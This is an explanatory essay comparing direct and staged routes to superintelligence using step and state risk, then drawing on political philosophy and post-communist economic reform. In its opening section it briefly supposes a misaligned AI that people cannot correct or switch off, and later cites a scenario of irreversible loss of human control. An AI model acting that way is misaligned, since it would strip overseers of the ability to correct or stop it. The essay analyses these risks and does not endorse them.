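# Direct and staged routes to advanced AI: which is safer, and when

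## What direct and staged routes are, and how their risks add up

A direct route to advanced artificial intelligence is a plan to reach the final goal without a planned stop on the way. A staged route has at least one planned stop, called a waystation, which its designers choose because the rest of the route looks easier or safer from there. People who agree that advanced AI could go very well or very badly still disagree about which route to take. The question is older than AI. Political philosophers argue over whether reformers need a picture of the ideal society, and economists argue over whether the formerly communist countries should have reformed all at once or gradually.

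For AI, the final goal is usually superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The most obvious place to stop on the way is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at about their level. Much of the worry about either concerns alignment, making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system far more capable than people might be impossible to correct or switch off.

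Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), founded in 2024 and led by Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy, is the clearest current example of a direct route. A July 2026 NVIDIA press release includes SSI's description of itself as the "first straight-shot SSI lab", with a safe superintelligence as its only product. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that companies selling products have to join a market race that forces difficult trade-offs on them, and that a company can avoid this by selling nothing until it is ready. But when asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, he answered "Maybe", and he also gave the case against it. He said that people understand what powerful AI is only by seeing it work, and that he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance.

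### Stops, steps and goals

People debating these routes often conflate how many stops are planned, how large and fast the steps are, and what kind of goal the planners have, but a plan can combine these in almost any way.

A stop counts as planned when somebody intends to stay there until some condition is met. Every route to superintelligence passes through weaker systems, so passing through AGI on the way does not make a route staged.

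The size and speed of steps is a separate matter from whether a route is direct or staged. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, contrasts a "hard takeoff", a swift and radical passage from AGI to superintelligence, with a "soft takeoff" that is much slower and more incremental. A soft takeoff is still direct if nobody intends to halt along the way. Sutskever told Patel that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, because "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan"; the open question was which system to release first. Gradualism in this sense is the view that change should come in small steps, each corrected in light of the last, and it doesn't require a waystation.

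A staged plan can also contain very large jumps. Some writers would like whole brain emulation, a working copy of a particular human brain running on a computer, to come before superintelligence. Such a plan has an intermediate stage, but the first emulation might arrive suddenly. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), says there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation, and doubts that the change would be slower than a transition to AI.

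Plans also differ in their goals. Some planners have an end state in mind and use waystations only as a means to reach it. Others aim for a waystation and leave open what comes after it, as in the proposal for "viatopia", an intermediate society from which later people could choose the destination. Someone could try to reach such a society in a single leap, or move gradually towards a fixed end state without stopping.

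Taking small steps and stopping partway need separate evidence. If small steps let engineers catch errors early, that is a reason to take them, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should stop for ten years halfway. Likewise, an argument for stopping doesn't show that the steps before and after the stop are small.

### Step risk and state risk

Bostrom's book is also the usual source for the distinction between two kinds of risk on a route, state risk and step risk. State risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows the longer one stays there. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. Unless someone learns to deflect them, the chance that one of a given size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. Step risk comes from making a transition, and it arises once, however long one waits beforehand. The standard example is the creation of the first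 superintelligence. Toby Ord, another philosopher, calls this transition risk in *The Precipice*.

If all the danger were state risk, faster progress would be safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a world in which the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress then means less time at each dangerous level, and stopping permanently at any level that carries some risk makes catastrophe certain in the long run. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

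Suppose instead that all the risk is step risk, so each new technology is an experiment with its own fixed chance of disaster. Running the experiments sooner or later then doesn't change the total risk, and the safest course is never to run the dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in their December 2025 abstract that stopping technological progress looks perfectly safe only if no risky technology exists yet.

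*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes both kinds of danger in AI development. State risk comes from deployed models, which have more chances to act against their developers' intentions the longer they are in use. Step risk comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. Spreading the same gains over more months therefore adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A pause prevents new steps while it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous. By this account, delay improves safety only if people use the time to make the later steps or states safer.

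The line between step risk and state risk is not always sharp. Building nuclear weapons was a step, but it created a lasting risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another case that is hard to classify, in which smaller harms that look merely ethical or social accumulate until they cross a critical threshold. This resembles state risk in having no single dangerous transition, but the danger in any year would depend on the damage already done.

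### Multiplying the risks

To survive a route, a civilisation has to get through every transition on it and every year in between. If p is the step risk of a transition, s the state risk per year of a stage and t the number of years that the stage lasts, the chance of getting through is:

Survival = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × exp(−(s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + …))

A state risk of 0.5% a year adds up to 0.05 over ten years. Taking the exponential accounts for compounding, so the chance of getting through the decade without catastrophe is exp(−0.05), or about 95.1%.

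In this example with invented numbers, the direct route has a single step with a 20% risk, so the chance of survival is 80%. The staged route has two steps, with risks of 5% and 8%, and a ten-year stop between them that carries a 0.5% risk each year. Its chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.951, or about 83%, which makes it slightly safer. If the stop carries a 1% risk each year instead, survival falls to about 79% and the direct route is slightly safer. The table also varies the length of the stop.

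| State risk at the waystation | 5-year stop | 10-year stop | 20-year stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.5% a year | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| 1% a year | 83% | 79% | 72% |
| 2% a year | 79% | 72% | 59% |

The break-even point comes from taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. On this scale, the direct step's risk is 0.223 (−ln 0.8), and the two smaller steps' risks total 0.135. The difference, 0.088, is the most risk that waiting can add before the staged route loses its advantage. Over ten years, that is just under 0.9% a year. At 0.5% a year, the stop could last almost eighteen years before the advantage was gone.

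Splitting a step in two does not by itself reduce the risk. Two steps with a risk of about 10.6% each leave the same 80% chance of survival as one step with a risk of 20%, before counting any risk from the wait. Anyone who favours a staged route therefore needs a reason to think the smaller steps carry less total risk than the large one.

A state risk near 0.9% a year would mean a nearly 60% chance of catastrophe over a century, which is far higher than Ord's estimates for existing dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses those estimates to compare the harms of delaying superintelligence with the benefits. Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. Dangers of that size come to a few thousandths of a percent per year, so a ten-year wait would add almost no risk. Ord's estimate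 for engineered pandemics is higher, at about 1 in 30 this century, but that is still only around 0.03% a year if spread evenly.

Bostrom likewise judges the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low next to the step risk of AI. *Superintelligence 27* records an objection from Kenzi Amodei that this state risk may be higher. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so some stage between a star's birth and such a civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. If that stage is still ahead of us, something usually stops civilisations like ours. An AI that destroyed its makers and then colonised space would be as visible as they would have been, so whatever stops them more likely comes before AI. This is weak evidence for a higher estimate, because the hard stage may be far in the past, such as the origin of life, and a commenter on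 the same notes pointed out that an AI could wipe out its makers and never leave the planet.

The state risk in the formula is the risk at the waystation, which may be very different from the risk today. Gan shows how much this can matter in a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements. At the start of an eighteen-month sprint, when AI has just automated software engineering, a month's halt would carry only about a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. At the end, when AI outclasses top experts at virtually everything, the scenario's figures imply a risk of about 45% for one month if nothing improved in the meantime. Stopping at that point could be the most dangerous part of the whole route.

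### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every survival as equally good. *A simple model of AI deployment risk*, which weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of deploying, acknowledges that it ignores differences between good outcomes. Small differences in how good the outcomes are can change which route is better. In the example with 0.5% a year, the staged route loses its lead if its future is worth about 4% less than the direct route's. At 1% a year, it regains the lead if its future is worth a little over 1% more.

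The end state also gets a state risk of zero, on the reasoning in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to remove all the remaining dangers. If it could not, the direct route would keep accumulating risk during the ten years that the staged route spends at its waystation, so arriving early would be less beneficial.

Then the steps depend on one another. Bostrom thinks that emulations would probably make the first transition safer, but they would leave a second one, to AI, still to come. By the account in *Superintelligence 27*, that second transition should be less explosive, since emulations would already be numerous and fast, yet he finds the total effect unclear. Knowledge carries over as well. Suppose ten years of study brought the second step in the example down from 8% to 4%. Survival at 1% a year would then be about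 83%, and the staged route would be ahead again. Gan models safety research as a stock of knowledge that protects every later system, and in that scenario a twelve-month pause at the start takes the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is an input, though. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the model would produce it, and nobody has measured that productivity. (How long a pause ought to be is the subject of later work by Bostrom.)

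Lock-in is harder to include in a product of probabilities. It occurs when an arrangement becomes so entrenched that later people cannot change it. A waystation risks lock-in because somebody has to hold the world there, and they may come to prefer staying. This can put a much better future out of reach without a catastrophe, and the formula leaves out that loss. Staying also prolongs exposure to catastrophe. If that risk is 0.5% a year, the chance of surviving at the waystation halves about every 139 years.

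Rivals complicate everything above, because the formula treats the world as a single actor. If one developer stops, a less careful one may still take the step it wanted to postpone. Gan represents this as a deadline, under which nobody may delay a milestone by more months than a rival would need to catch up. Rivals also add risk to the direct route. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to respond to another state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage, and the 20% figure does not include that danger.

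Actors can also disagree about the better route while accepting the same technical estimates. A government under nuclear threat cares about its own survival, and its yearly risk of destruction is higher than humanity's. If the yearly risk is 0.5% for humanity and 1% for the government, the government would choose the direct route in the example where humanity as a whole would do better to stop. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that publishing a safety technique might therefore increase the total danger, if it makes deployment safe enough to tempt a self-interested actor while the risk is still too high for everyone else.

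## Does reform need a picture of the ideal? The dispute in political philosophy

Anyone comparing routes to advanced AI assumes that somebody knows where they lead, and political philosophers disagree about whether reformers need to know their destination. Some think that a society can't pursue justice sensibly until it knows what a perfectly just society would be like, because a reform that helps today can prevent something better later. Others think that people can recognise and remove injustices without a theory of perfection, and that nobody understands a distant ideal well enough to use it as a guide.

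The modern dispute starts with John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) splits the subject into ideal and nonideal theory. Ideal theory is the search for the principles that would govern a perfectly just society, assuming that almost everyone follows them and that the society is not too poor or troubled to put them into practice. Nonideal theory deals with actual injustice, including questions such as when civil disobedience is permissible. Rawls thinks ideal theory has to come first, mainly because it gives reformers a standard for judging existing institutions and a long-term target. An ideal could be useful for one of these purposes but not the other, and Rawls's critics and defenders are often not discussing the same one.

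### Why an improvement might block the way

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), A. John Simmons defends Rawls's view that ideal theory comes before nonideal theory, chiefly by defending a fully just society as the target of reform. Rawls requires a reform to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. Simmons takes "effective" to mean effective in bringing about a fully just society, so removing one injustice is not enough if it makes the others harder to remove.

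Suppose the best attainable society has both a generous welfare state and open borders. Opening the borders first would help many people, but some fear it would erode support for welfare and prevent the second reform. Starting with welfare might keep both reforms possible. Somebody who looks only at the immediate benefit of each reform would miss this reason to start with welfare. Simmons's test can also approve a reform that makes a society less just for a while, as long as it is permissible in itself and part of a workable programme for reaching full justice.

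The argument depends on reforms being hard to undo. If the society could easily close its borders again and then expand welfare, choosing the wrong order would only waste time. Reformers also have to know enough about the goal to tell which early steps lead there. Steinhoff (2015), in *The Uselessness of Rawls's "Ideal Theory"*, claims that Simmons and other recent defenders of Rawls fail to rebut the charge that his theory is useless for the real world. He accepts that some kinds of ideal theory are useful, but not that Rawls's is one of them.

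### Reform without a destination

Karl Popper had attacked long-term targets decades earlier, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasts utopian engineering, which starts from a blueprint of the whole society, with piecemeal social engineering, which looks for the most urgent evils and fights them one at a time. He favors the piecemeal method largely because governments can learn from it. A government that changes one institution, such as health insurance, can see whether the change worked and repair it if it didn't. If it rebuilds everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Popper adds that rebuilding a whole society takes concentrated power, and that rulers who suppress complaints don't hear about their own mistakes.

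Popper also objects to pursuing an ideal gradually. A large reconstruction takes generations, and in that time people's idea of the best society is likely to change. The steps they have already taken may lead away from the new aim, and if they turn towards it they run the same risk again. (William MacAskill uses Popper's argument to support aiming for an intermediate society.) Defenders of ideals reply that a target can be a best guess that people revise as they learn. That works only if steps towards the current ideal usually also lead towards the revised one.

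Amartya Sen's criticism is mostly about using the ideal as a standard for comparing options. In "What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?" (2006), he distinguishes a transcendental approach, which identifies perfectly just arrangements, from a comparative approach, which ranks the options people have. He argues that the first is neither sufficient nor necessary for the second. Someone who knows that the Mona Lisa is the best picture in the world still doesn't know whether a particular Picasso is better than a particular Van Gogh, and someone can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest.

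Sen points out that how closely a society resembles the ideal is a poor guide to its value. A person who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is. Someone who still wants to rank societies by their closeness to the ideal could measure closeness by something that matters in itself, such as how little oppression a society contains. But then we can compare the amounts of oppression in two societies directly, and the ideal of a society with none adds nothing to the comparison.

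Sen doesn't need a complete ranking either. Kamm explains in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen thinks people can answer some questions of comparative justice without being able to answer all of them. For example, they can be sure that abolishing slavery makes a society more just even if they can't rank two tax systems. Kamm also notes that Sen both claims to do without the ideal in theory and declines to pursue it in practice.

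Simmons can accept that comparing two societies doesn't require a picture of the ideal and still argue that choosing reforms does. Knowing which of two nearby mountains is higher doesn't tell a climber which one is on the way to the highest. Sen could answer by ranking whole sequences of reforms, including their later effects. This would account for reforms that block later improvements without needing a picture of the ideal, but it would require forecasts that look as far ahead as Simmons's. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) rejects the claim in Sen's later book that theories of perfect justice are redundant, but agrees that philosophers should spend more of their effort on changes that would make societies more just.

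### The theorem of the second best

Sen's wine example has a more exact counterpart in economics. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published "The General Theory of Second Best" in 1956, with encouragement from the economist Harry Johnson (Gradoz 2025, *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*). An economy reaches its optimum only if it meets a set of conditions. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when an economy cannot meet one of them, it is not always best to meet as many of the others as possible. Economists had tended to assume that it was.

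Let F be welfare, and let Φ = 0 express the limits on what the economy can produce. Write Fᵢ for the extra welfare from one more unit of good i, and Φᵢ for the resources that the unit uses up. At the optimum, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every good i, where good n serves as the standard of comparison. Otherwise the economy could raise welfare by making a little less of one good and a little more of another. Now suppose that some obstacle keeps this equality from holding for good 1. The best attainable outcome then has to satisfy a different condition:

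Fᵢ = λΦᵢ + μCᵢ

Here λ is the value of the resources, μ measures the loss the obstacle causes, and Cᵢ is the effect of one more unit of good i on the obstacle. Because of the extra term, the old equalities generally fail for the other goods too, even where nothing prevents the economy from meeting them. They hold only in special cases, such as when the other goods don't affect the obstacle.

A polluting monopoly is a good example. Suppose customers will pay 20 − Q per unit when Q units are on sale, and each unit costs 4 to make and does 6 worth of damage to people downstream. The optimum requires both competition and a tax equal to the damage. The table gives the total benefit to everyone, after subtracting production costs and damage.

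| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 48 (8 units) | 37.5 (5 units) |
| Competition | 32 (16 units) | 50 (10 units) |

Breaking up the monopoly or taxing the pollution makes people worse off if done alone, but doing both makes them slightly better off. The monopolist's high price was holding pollution down, so breaking up the monopoly alone doubles both output and pollution damage. If the tax is politically impossible, the monopoly should stay.

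The theorem shows that counting the features a society shares with the ideal is an unreliable way to measure progress. The untaxed monopoly meets neither condition of the optimum, yet it is better than both arrangements that meet one. But piecemeal reform can fail too, because reformers who tried the two reforms separately would reject each of them and never find the arrangement worth 50.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theorem can apply to abstract principles such as liberty or equality, not just to institutions. Many philosophers think such principles are beyond its reach, so an ideal theorist might try to avoid the theorem by defending principles instead of institutions. But the mathematics isn't specific to prices or goods, and the same reasoning can apply to which principles to put into practice when a society can't fully satisfy them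 all.

### Gaus's landscape

Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) combines the blocked path and the second best in a single model. Imagine six social arrangements in a row, each a little different from its neighbours, with justice scores of 5, 6, 4, 3, 7 and 10. A society that starts at 5 and accepts only improvements moves to 6 and stops there, because the next arrangement is worth 4. It has reached a local peak. The ideal, at 10, lies beyond two arrangements that are worse than the one it already has. (Had the society started at 3, it would have climbed to 10 without knowing that the ideal was there.)

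Should it leave 6 anyway? Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, and suppose that the society ends up at 3 if it fails. Leaving has the higher expected value if

10p + 3(1 − p) > 6

which means that p must exceed 3/7, or about 43%. The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions. If a failed attempt would leave the society at 5, a 20% chance is enough to break even. If the supposed ideal turns out to be worth only 8, with failure still at 3, the society needs 60%.

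The calculation also leaves out how people fare on the way to the ideal. Suppose each arrangement lasts one generation. Compared with staying at 6, the society loses 2 in the first generation and 3 in the second, then gains 1 in the third and 4 in the fourth. Even if it were certain to reach the ideal, it would break even only at the end of its first generation there, and the gains would go to different people from those who bore the losses.

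Gaus's main worry is that nobody can estimate p. People understand arrangements close to their own, which he calls their neighbourhood, because their social science rests on experience of such arrangements. They have only hunches and hopes about more distant ones. They therefore face a dilemma that Gaus calls "The Choice", between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and the pursuit of a much less certain ideal (quoted from the book in *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal*, 2017).

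How common the dilemma is depends on how much institutions interact. Gaus borrows from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model, in which an organism has N genes and each interacts with K others. If K is zero, changing one gene changes the organism's fitness only a little, and the fitness landscape is smooth, with a single peak. If every gene interacts with every other, changing one can change fitness by any amount, so one variant's fitness doesn't help predict its neighbour's. Values of K between these extremes can produce rugged landscapes with many local peaks. Gaus thinks societies fall in this middle range, because the effect of one institution on justice depends on how the others work.

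Gaus (2018) works through an example in a reply to his critics. A society has to organise four domains (public goods, private goods, incomes and employment), and it can leave each to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote. That makes 81 possible arrangements, and ten domains would make 59,049. At present a bureaucracy supplies public goods and the market handles the other three domains, an arrangement that scores 50 for justice. The ideal, which scores 100, leaves private goods to the market and puts the other three domains to a vote.

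Letting people vote on public goods would bring this society closer to the ideal, but it could lower the score to 40, because the rich would keep their wealth and might control the vote. Giving a bureaucracy control of incomes could raise the score to 60, but in Gaus's example it leads away from the ideal, since it creates a powerful class of experts where there ought to be self-government. The next step towards the ideal would combine voting on public goods with bureaucratic control of incomes, and nobody has much idea how that would work. Gaus expects that a society that got that far would drastically revise its view of the ideal.

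If distance from the ideal is measured by counting domains, bureaucratic control of incomes leaves the society exactly as far away as before, with three of the four arranged differently from the ideal. It counts as a move away only because of how this particular view of justice judges bureaucrats. Gaus accepts that another perspective could put the same reform between the present and the ideal, and its adherents would then face no dilemma at this point. He concludes that people with different views can show each other improvements they would otherwise miss. But the most different perspectives, from which people might learn the most, are also the hardest to take seriously. He hopes that insights will pass through intermediaries, so that an evangelical Christian and a radical atheist who dismiss each other might still learn from each other through a Catholic scientist and a broad-minded secular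 one.

### Replies to Gaus

Wiens (2017) warns that a metaphor can hide parts of the subject it is meant to explain. Comparing public health to a thermostat helps explain the feedback between disease rates and vaccination rates, but someone who thought of public health only in that way would overlook budgets and local culture. Wiens prefers a plainer model in which reformers compare the feasible options and pick the most just. The model has no measure of similarity between options, so none is nearer the ideal than another and the dilemma disappears. Gaus answers that reformers have to care about similarity because they build new arrangements out of existing ones. He also denies that the landscape is still a metaphor, since its terms have exact definitions, as "player" does in game theory. Gaus seems right about societies that change by altering existing arrangements. Wiens's model fits better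 when several options are equally within reach, as they might be for people drafting a constitution after the old order has collapsed.

Rawlsians can also reply that the conflict may be rarer than Gaus suggests. Citizens who fight a local injustice often form their picture of a just society in the process, and the reform that would bring society closer to that picture may be the one they were going to make anyway. Gaus argues that with enough interacting institutions the dilemma is practically certain to arise somewhere, but his argument doesn't establish how often a given society would face the dilemma or how much that society would lose by choosing badly.

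Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) tried to quantify this with a simulation in *Pursuing social progress*. Each square on a 33 × 33 grid represents a possible society, neighbouring squares have similar values, and one square is the ideal. "Problem-solvers" move to the best of the eight surrounding squares until none is better than their own. "Ideal-seekers" move to the best of the three surrounding squares closest to the ideal. The number of peaks varied from 1 to 19. In a second experiment, they removed between 3% and 39% of the squares at random to represent societies that nobody could bring about in practice.

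| | Problem-solvers, open grid | Ideal-seekers, open grid | Problem-solvers, with gaps | Ideal-seekers, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the ideal | 35% | 100% | 31% | 67% |
| Average final value (ideal = 100) | 73 | 100 | 70 | about 79 |
| Steps that lower the value | 0% | 17% | 0% | 19% |
| Part of the path below the starting value | 0% | 12% | 0% | 15% |
| End below where they started | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

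On the open grid, about five in six of the ideal-seekers' steps involve no loss of justice, although some of them must have meant passing up a larger gain in another direction. If each step takes a generation, roughly one generation in six gives up some justice for the sake of the ideal. With nine or more peaks, only about 29% of the problem-solvers reach the ideal, but their average final value is around 78% of it because the lesser peaks where they get stuck are fairly high.

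Gaps hurt the ideal-seekers much more than the problem-solvers. When about a third of the squares are missing, only 39% of ideal-seekers reach the ideal. Across all the trials with gaps, ideal-seekers who fail end up at 37% of the ideal's value on average, compared with 56% for problem-solvers who fail. Some of this comes from the rule that ideal-seekers stop when all three squares ahead of them are missing, even if there is a way around. Hankins and colleagues considered letting them go around, but doubted that someone who moves away from the ideal without a map of the whole path is still aiming at it.

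The simulation tests whether pursuing a known ideal is worth the sacrifices. It often is when the ground is open, and less clearly so when it isn't. This doesn't resolve Gaus's objection, because the simulated ideal-seekers know exactly where the ideal is and it never moves. If they could be wrong about where it is, as Gaus and Popper both expect, they would presumably do worse, but nobody has yet run that version.

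An ideal may also have a use that the grid can't represent. After the wars of the twentieth century and the Holocaust, Rawls wanted to know whether a reasonably just society was possible for human beings. A convincing description of one could give people a reason to keep trying, even if it didn't help them decide what to do next.

### What each side has to assume

Simmons's argument holds only if early reforms can permanently block later ones and people can tell in advance which reforms will do so. The first condition is plausible for some reforms, such as those that create a powerful group with an interest in keeping them. The second is harder to defend because it requires reliable forecasts over generations.

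Sen's approach is enough in practice only if the best available improvement rarely rules out something much better, or if reformers can see when it does. Popper's method depends instead on mistakes showing up soon and being easy to repair, so it offers little protection against a reform that does permanent damage or whose harm takes fifty years to appear.

Some reformers therefore look for changes that make later changes easier, whatever the destination turns out to be. One example is a law that expires unless the legislature renews it. In the row of six arrangements, a reliable way back from 3 to 5 would cut the chance of success that the society needs from 43% to 20%. Being able to reverse changes helps both ideal-seekers and problem-solvers, but it may make a society's achievements as easy to undo as its mistakes.

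Gaus has to assume that our knowledge of social arrangements gets worse quickly as they become less like our own. His comparison with industry suggests a way round this. He says a manufacturer sensibly puts most of its research teams to work on small modifications and a few on radical designs that may fail. A society can't live under two constitutions at once, but it can look at its neighbours, which may already have arrangements very different from its own. The reformers who took over from communist governments could see working market economies in other countries, but they didn't know how to make the transition.

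## Rapid and gradual reform after communism

Between 1989 and 1991 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, and more than two dozen countries set out to replace central planning with markets. Some tried to make most of the change at once, an approach known as the "big bang" or "shock therapy", while others spread it over many years. China had already begun adding markets to its planned economy in the late 1970s, with the Communist Party still in power. These reforms are probably the largest real test of direct against staged change, although nobody designed them as an experiment and the countries started from very different conditions.

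### Poland, Russia and China

Poland was the first to reform rapidly. The American economists David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs were advising Solidarity, the trade union movement that led the country's first noncommunist government. Their *Summary of the Proposed Economic Program of Solidarity* (1989) called for a "sudden and comprehensive jump to a market economy". Consumer prices rose 636% in the year to December 1989. On 1 January 1990 the new government removed most of the remaining price controls, leaving about 5% of prices under state control. It cut subsidies, devalued the currency from 6,500 to 9,500 zlotys to the dollar, and let importers buy foreign money freely at that rate. It also abolished most limits on imports from the West and taxed large wage rises at state firms at 200% or more to stop wages from chasing prices.

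Consumer prices were 78% higher in January than in December, but by March monthly inflation was down to about 5% and most queues had gone. Official output fell by about 18% over 1990 and 1991. Growth returned in 1992, and by 1996 output was above its 1989 level. Some parts of the programme took much longer than others, and Lipton and Sachs (1990), in *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe*, expected the sale of state firms to private owners to take many years. But the programme was still a direct route, because nobody planned to stop halfway.

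Russia tried something similar two years later. On 2 January 1992 Yegor Gaidar's government freed most prices, and it began mass privatisation later that year. But it kept control of energy prices, and the central bank was soon lending heavily to state firms again. Inflation in 1992 was about 2,500%, and Gaidar lost office in December. Officially measured output fell by about 14.5% that year and kept falling for most of the decade. By 1998 it was more than 40% below its 1989 level.

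China kept its plan and let a market grow beside it. Under the plan, a factory had to deliver a fixed quantity of goods at a price set by the state. In the mid-1980s the government adopted a general policy of letting factories sell anything beyond that quantity at market prices. The same steel could therefore have two prices, an arrangement known as the dual-track system. When the government tried in 1988 to quickly free many of the remaining state-set prices, people began panic buying and the government retreated. But the market kept growing, and by the mid-1990s the plan covered only a small part of the economy.

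China's economy grew by about 9% a year over the last 22 years of the twentieth century, according to *How Reform Worked in China* (Qian, 2002). The number of people in absolute poverty fell from over 250 million to about 50 million. China's leaders did not officially adopt a market economy as their goal until 1992, so for much of this period they reformed gradually without an agreed end state.

### The case for doing everything at once

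Lipton and Sachs argue that market reforms depend on one another. If the government cuts off cheap credit while prices are still arbitrary, the wrong firms go bankrupt. Prices can't settle while people have more money to spend than there are goods to buy, and firms won't respond sensibly to the new prices if the state still covers their losses. Making one change without the others can leave people worse off, as with the polluting monopoly in the theory of the second best.

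Their main evidence is Poland's experience of partial reform. Between 1982 and 1989 the communist government cut the share of production inputs that it allocated centrally from 70% to about 10%. But through special contracts and programmes, the state was still involved in about 80% of sales of producer goods in 1986. Only 11 state firms closed after the government passed a bankruptcy law in 1983. Managers with more freedom over pay agreed to workers' demands, since no owner stood to lose by it. In August 1989, a few months after agreeing that wages would rise with prices, the last communist government freed most food prices. They rose 180% that month, and hyperinflation followed.

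Partial reform can also send resources to less valuable uses. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Transition to a Market Economy*, model a reform like Russia's in 1988, in which producers may sell to private firms at free prices but must charge state firms the official price. Suppose a tonne of steel is worth 100 to a state car plant, which may pay only 50 for it. A private workshop values the steel at 70 and offers 60, so the steelworks sells to the workshop and the economy loses 30. This loss would not occur under a working plan, which would have ordered the steel sent to the car plant, or in a full market, where the car plant would have outbid the workshop.

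Lipton and Sachs also made a political case for speed. They thought a new government could impose hard measures most easily at the start, before workers and managers in declining industries had organised against it. They doubted that officials who had spent their careers in central planning could handle subtle tasks such as regulating monopoly prices. Opening the borders to imports would create competition with little work from those officials. This second argument counts against waystations in general, because a halfway arrangement may be harder to administer than what comes before or after it.

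Advocates of rapid reform also think that official statistics exaggerate the harm it does. Suppose people have 125 zlotys to spend on 100 loaves at a fixed price of 1 zloty. In Lipton and Sachs's model, they queue until the lost time is worth 20 loaves to them. If the price rises to 1.25 zlotys, measured real income falls by 20%, but people get the same bread and no longer queue for it. In Polish opinion polls, the share of people who called their material well-being at least "not bad" rose from about 13% in September 1989 to 27% in March 1990, even though measured real wages had fallen. These polls are encouraging, but Lipton and Sachs were judging their own advice on three months of data, and they expected unemployment to keep rising sharply.

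### What a first step is worth

The argument for reforming in stages is that the reform may be a mistake. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995), a government chooses the speed and order of its reforms without knowing how they will turn out. A gradual package can be easier to start because the government learns something about the later steps from the first one, while it is still easy to turn back.

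Suppose a reform is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 8. If the government adopts the full reform at once and it fails, the government can reverse it and limit the total loss to 6. Alternatively, the government can begin with a small step that brings a loss of 1 and reveals whether the full reform would work. Reversing this step brings a further loss of 2.

Leap: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = +2

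Stages: ½ × (10 − 1) + ½ × (−1 − 2) = +3

Staging is better here because the government learns something useful from the first step while it can still act on it with little loss. If it learned nothing, it would have lost 1 and still faced the same gamble, and staging would be worth only +1. The loss from turning back after the first step must also be small. If it were more than 4, the government would do better to leap, even though it would learn everything from the first step.

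The odds of success also matter. With these payoffs, leaping is worthwhile only if the reform has more than a 37.5% chance of working, while staging is worthwhile above 25%. A government that puts the chance at 30% would try the reform in stages or not at all. Above 75%, leaping is better, because the test usually confirms what the government already expected. This explains part of the disagreement about Poland. Lipton and Sachs could see market economies working next door, and they were much more confident of success than someone who doubted that market institutions would work in a formerly communist country.

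They could also argue that governments learn little from a small step. If reforms work only in combination, trying one alone is a poor test of the whole. The failure of Poland's partial reforms in the 1980s did not show that a full market would fail there. A government that drew that conclusion would have rejected a reform that later succeeded.

Dewatripont and Roland give two further reasons to choose the order of reforms carefully. Early steps can create groups who want the later ones, and gradual reform may encourage more investment, because after a big bang businesses may wait to see whether the new system lasts. In the 1993 version of their paper, they add that this investment can make reform harder to reverse. That protects a good reform but also makes a bad one harder to undo, so the government needs to learn from the first step before many businesses have invested.

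### Who gains from stopping halfway

Many economists expected the losers from reform to be its main opponents. They thought reform would make life worse before making it better, a pattern known as the J-curve, and that voters would remove the reformers before the benefits arrived. This resembles Gaus's landscape, where a society has to cross a valley to reach higher ground. The usual advice was therefore to protect reforming governments from public pressure.

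Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, found that the politics had gone differently. Voters did throw out reforming governments in six of the eleven countries that had reformed the furthest, but the new governments mostly left the reforms in place. The World Bank's scores for market liberalisation fell in only two postcommunist countries between 1989 and 1994, and only slightly. The most common obstacle to further reform was people who had done well out of the early reforms.

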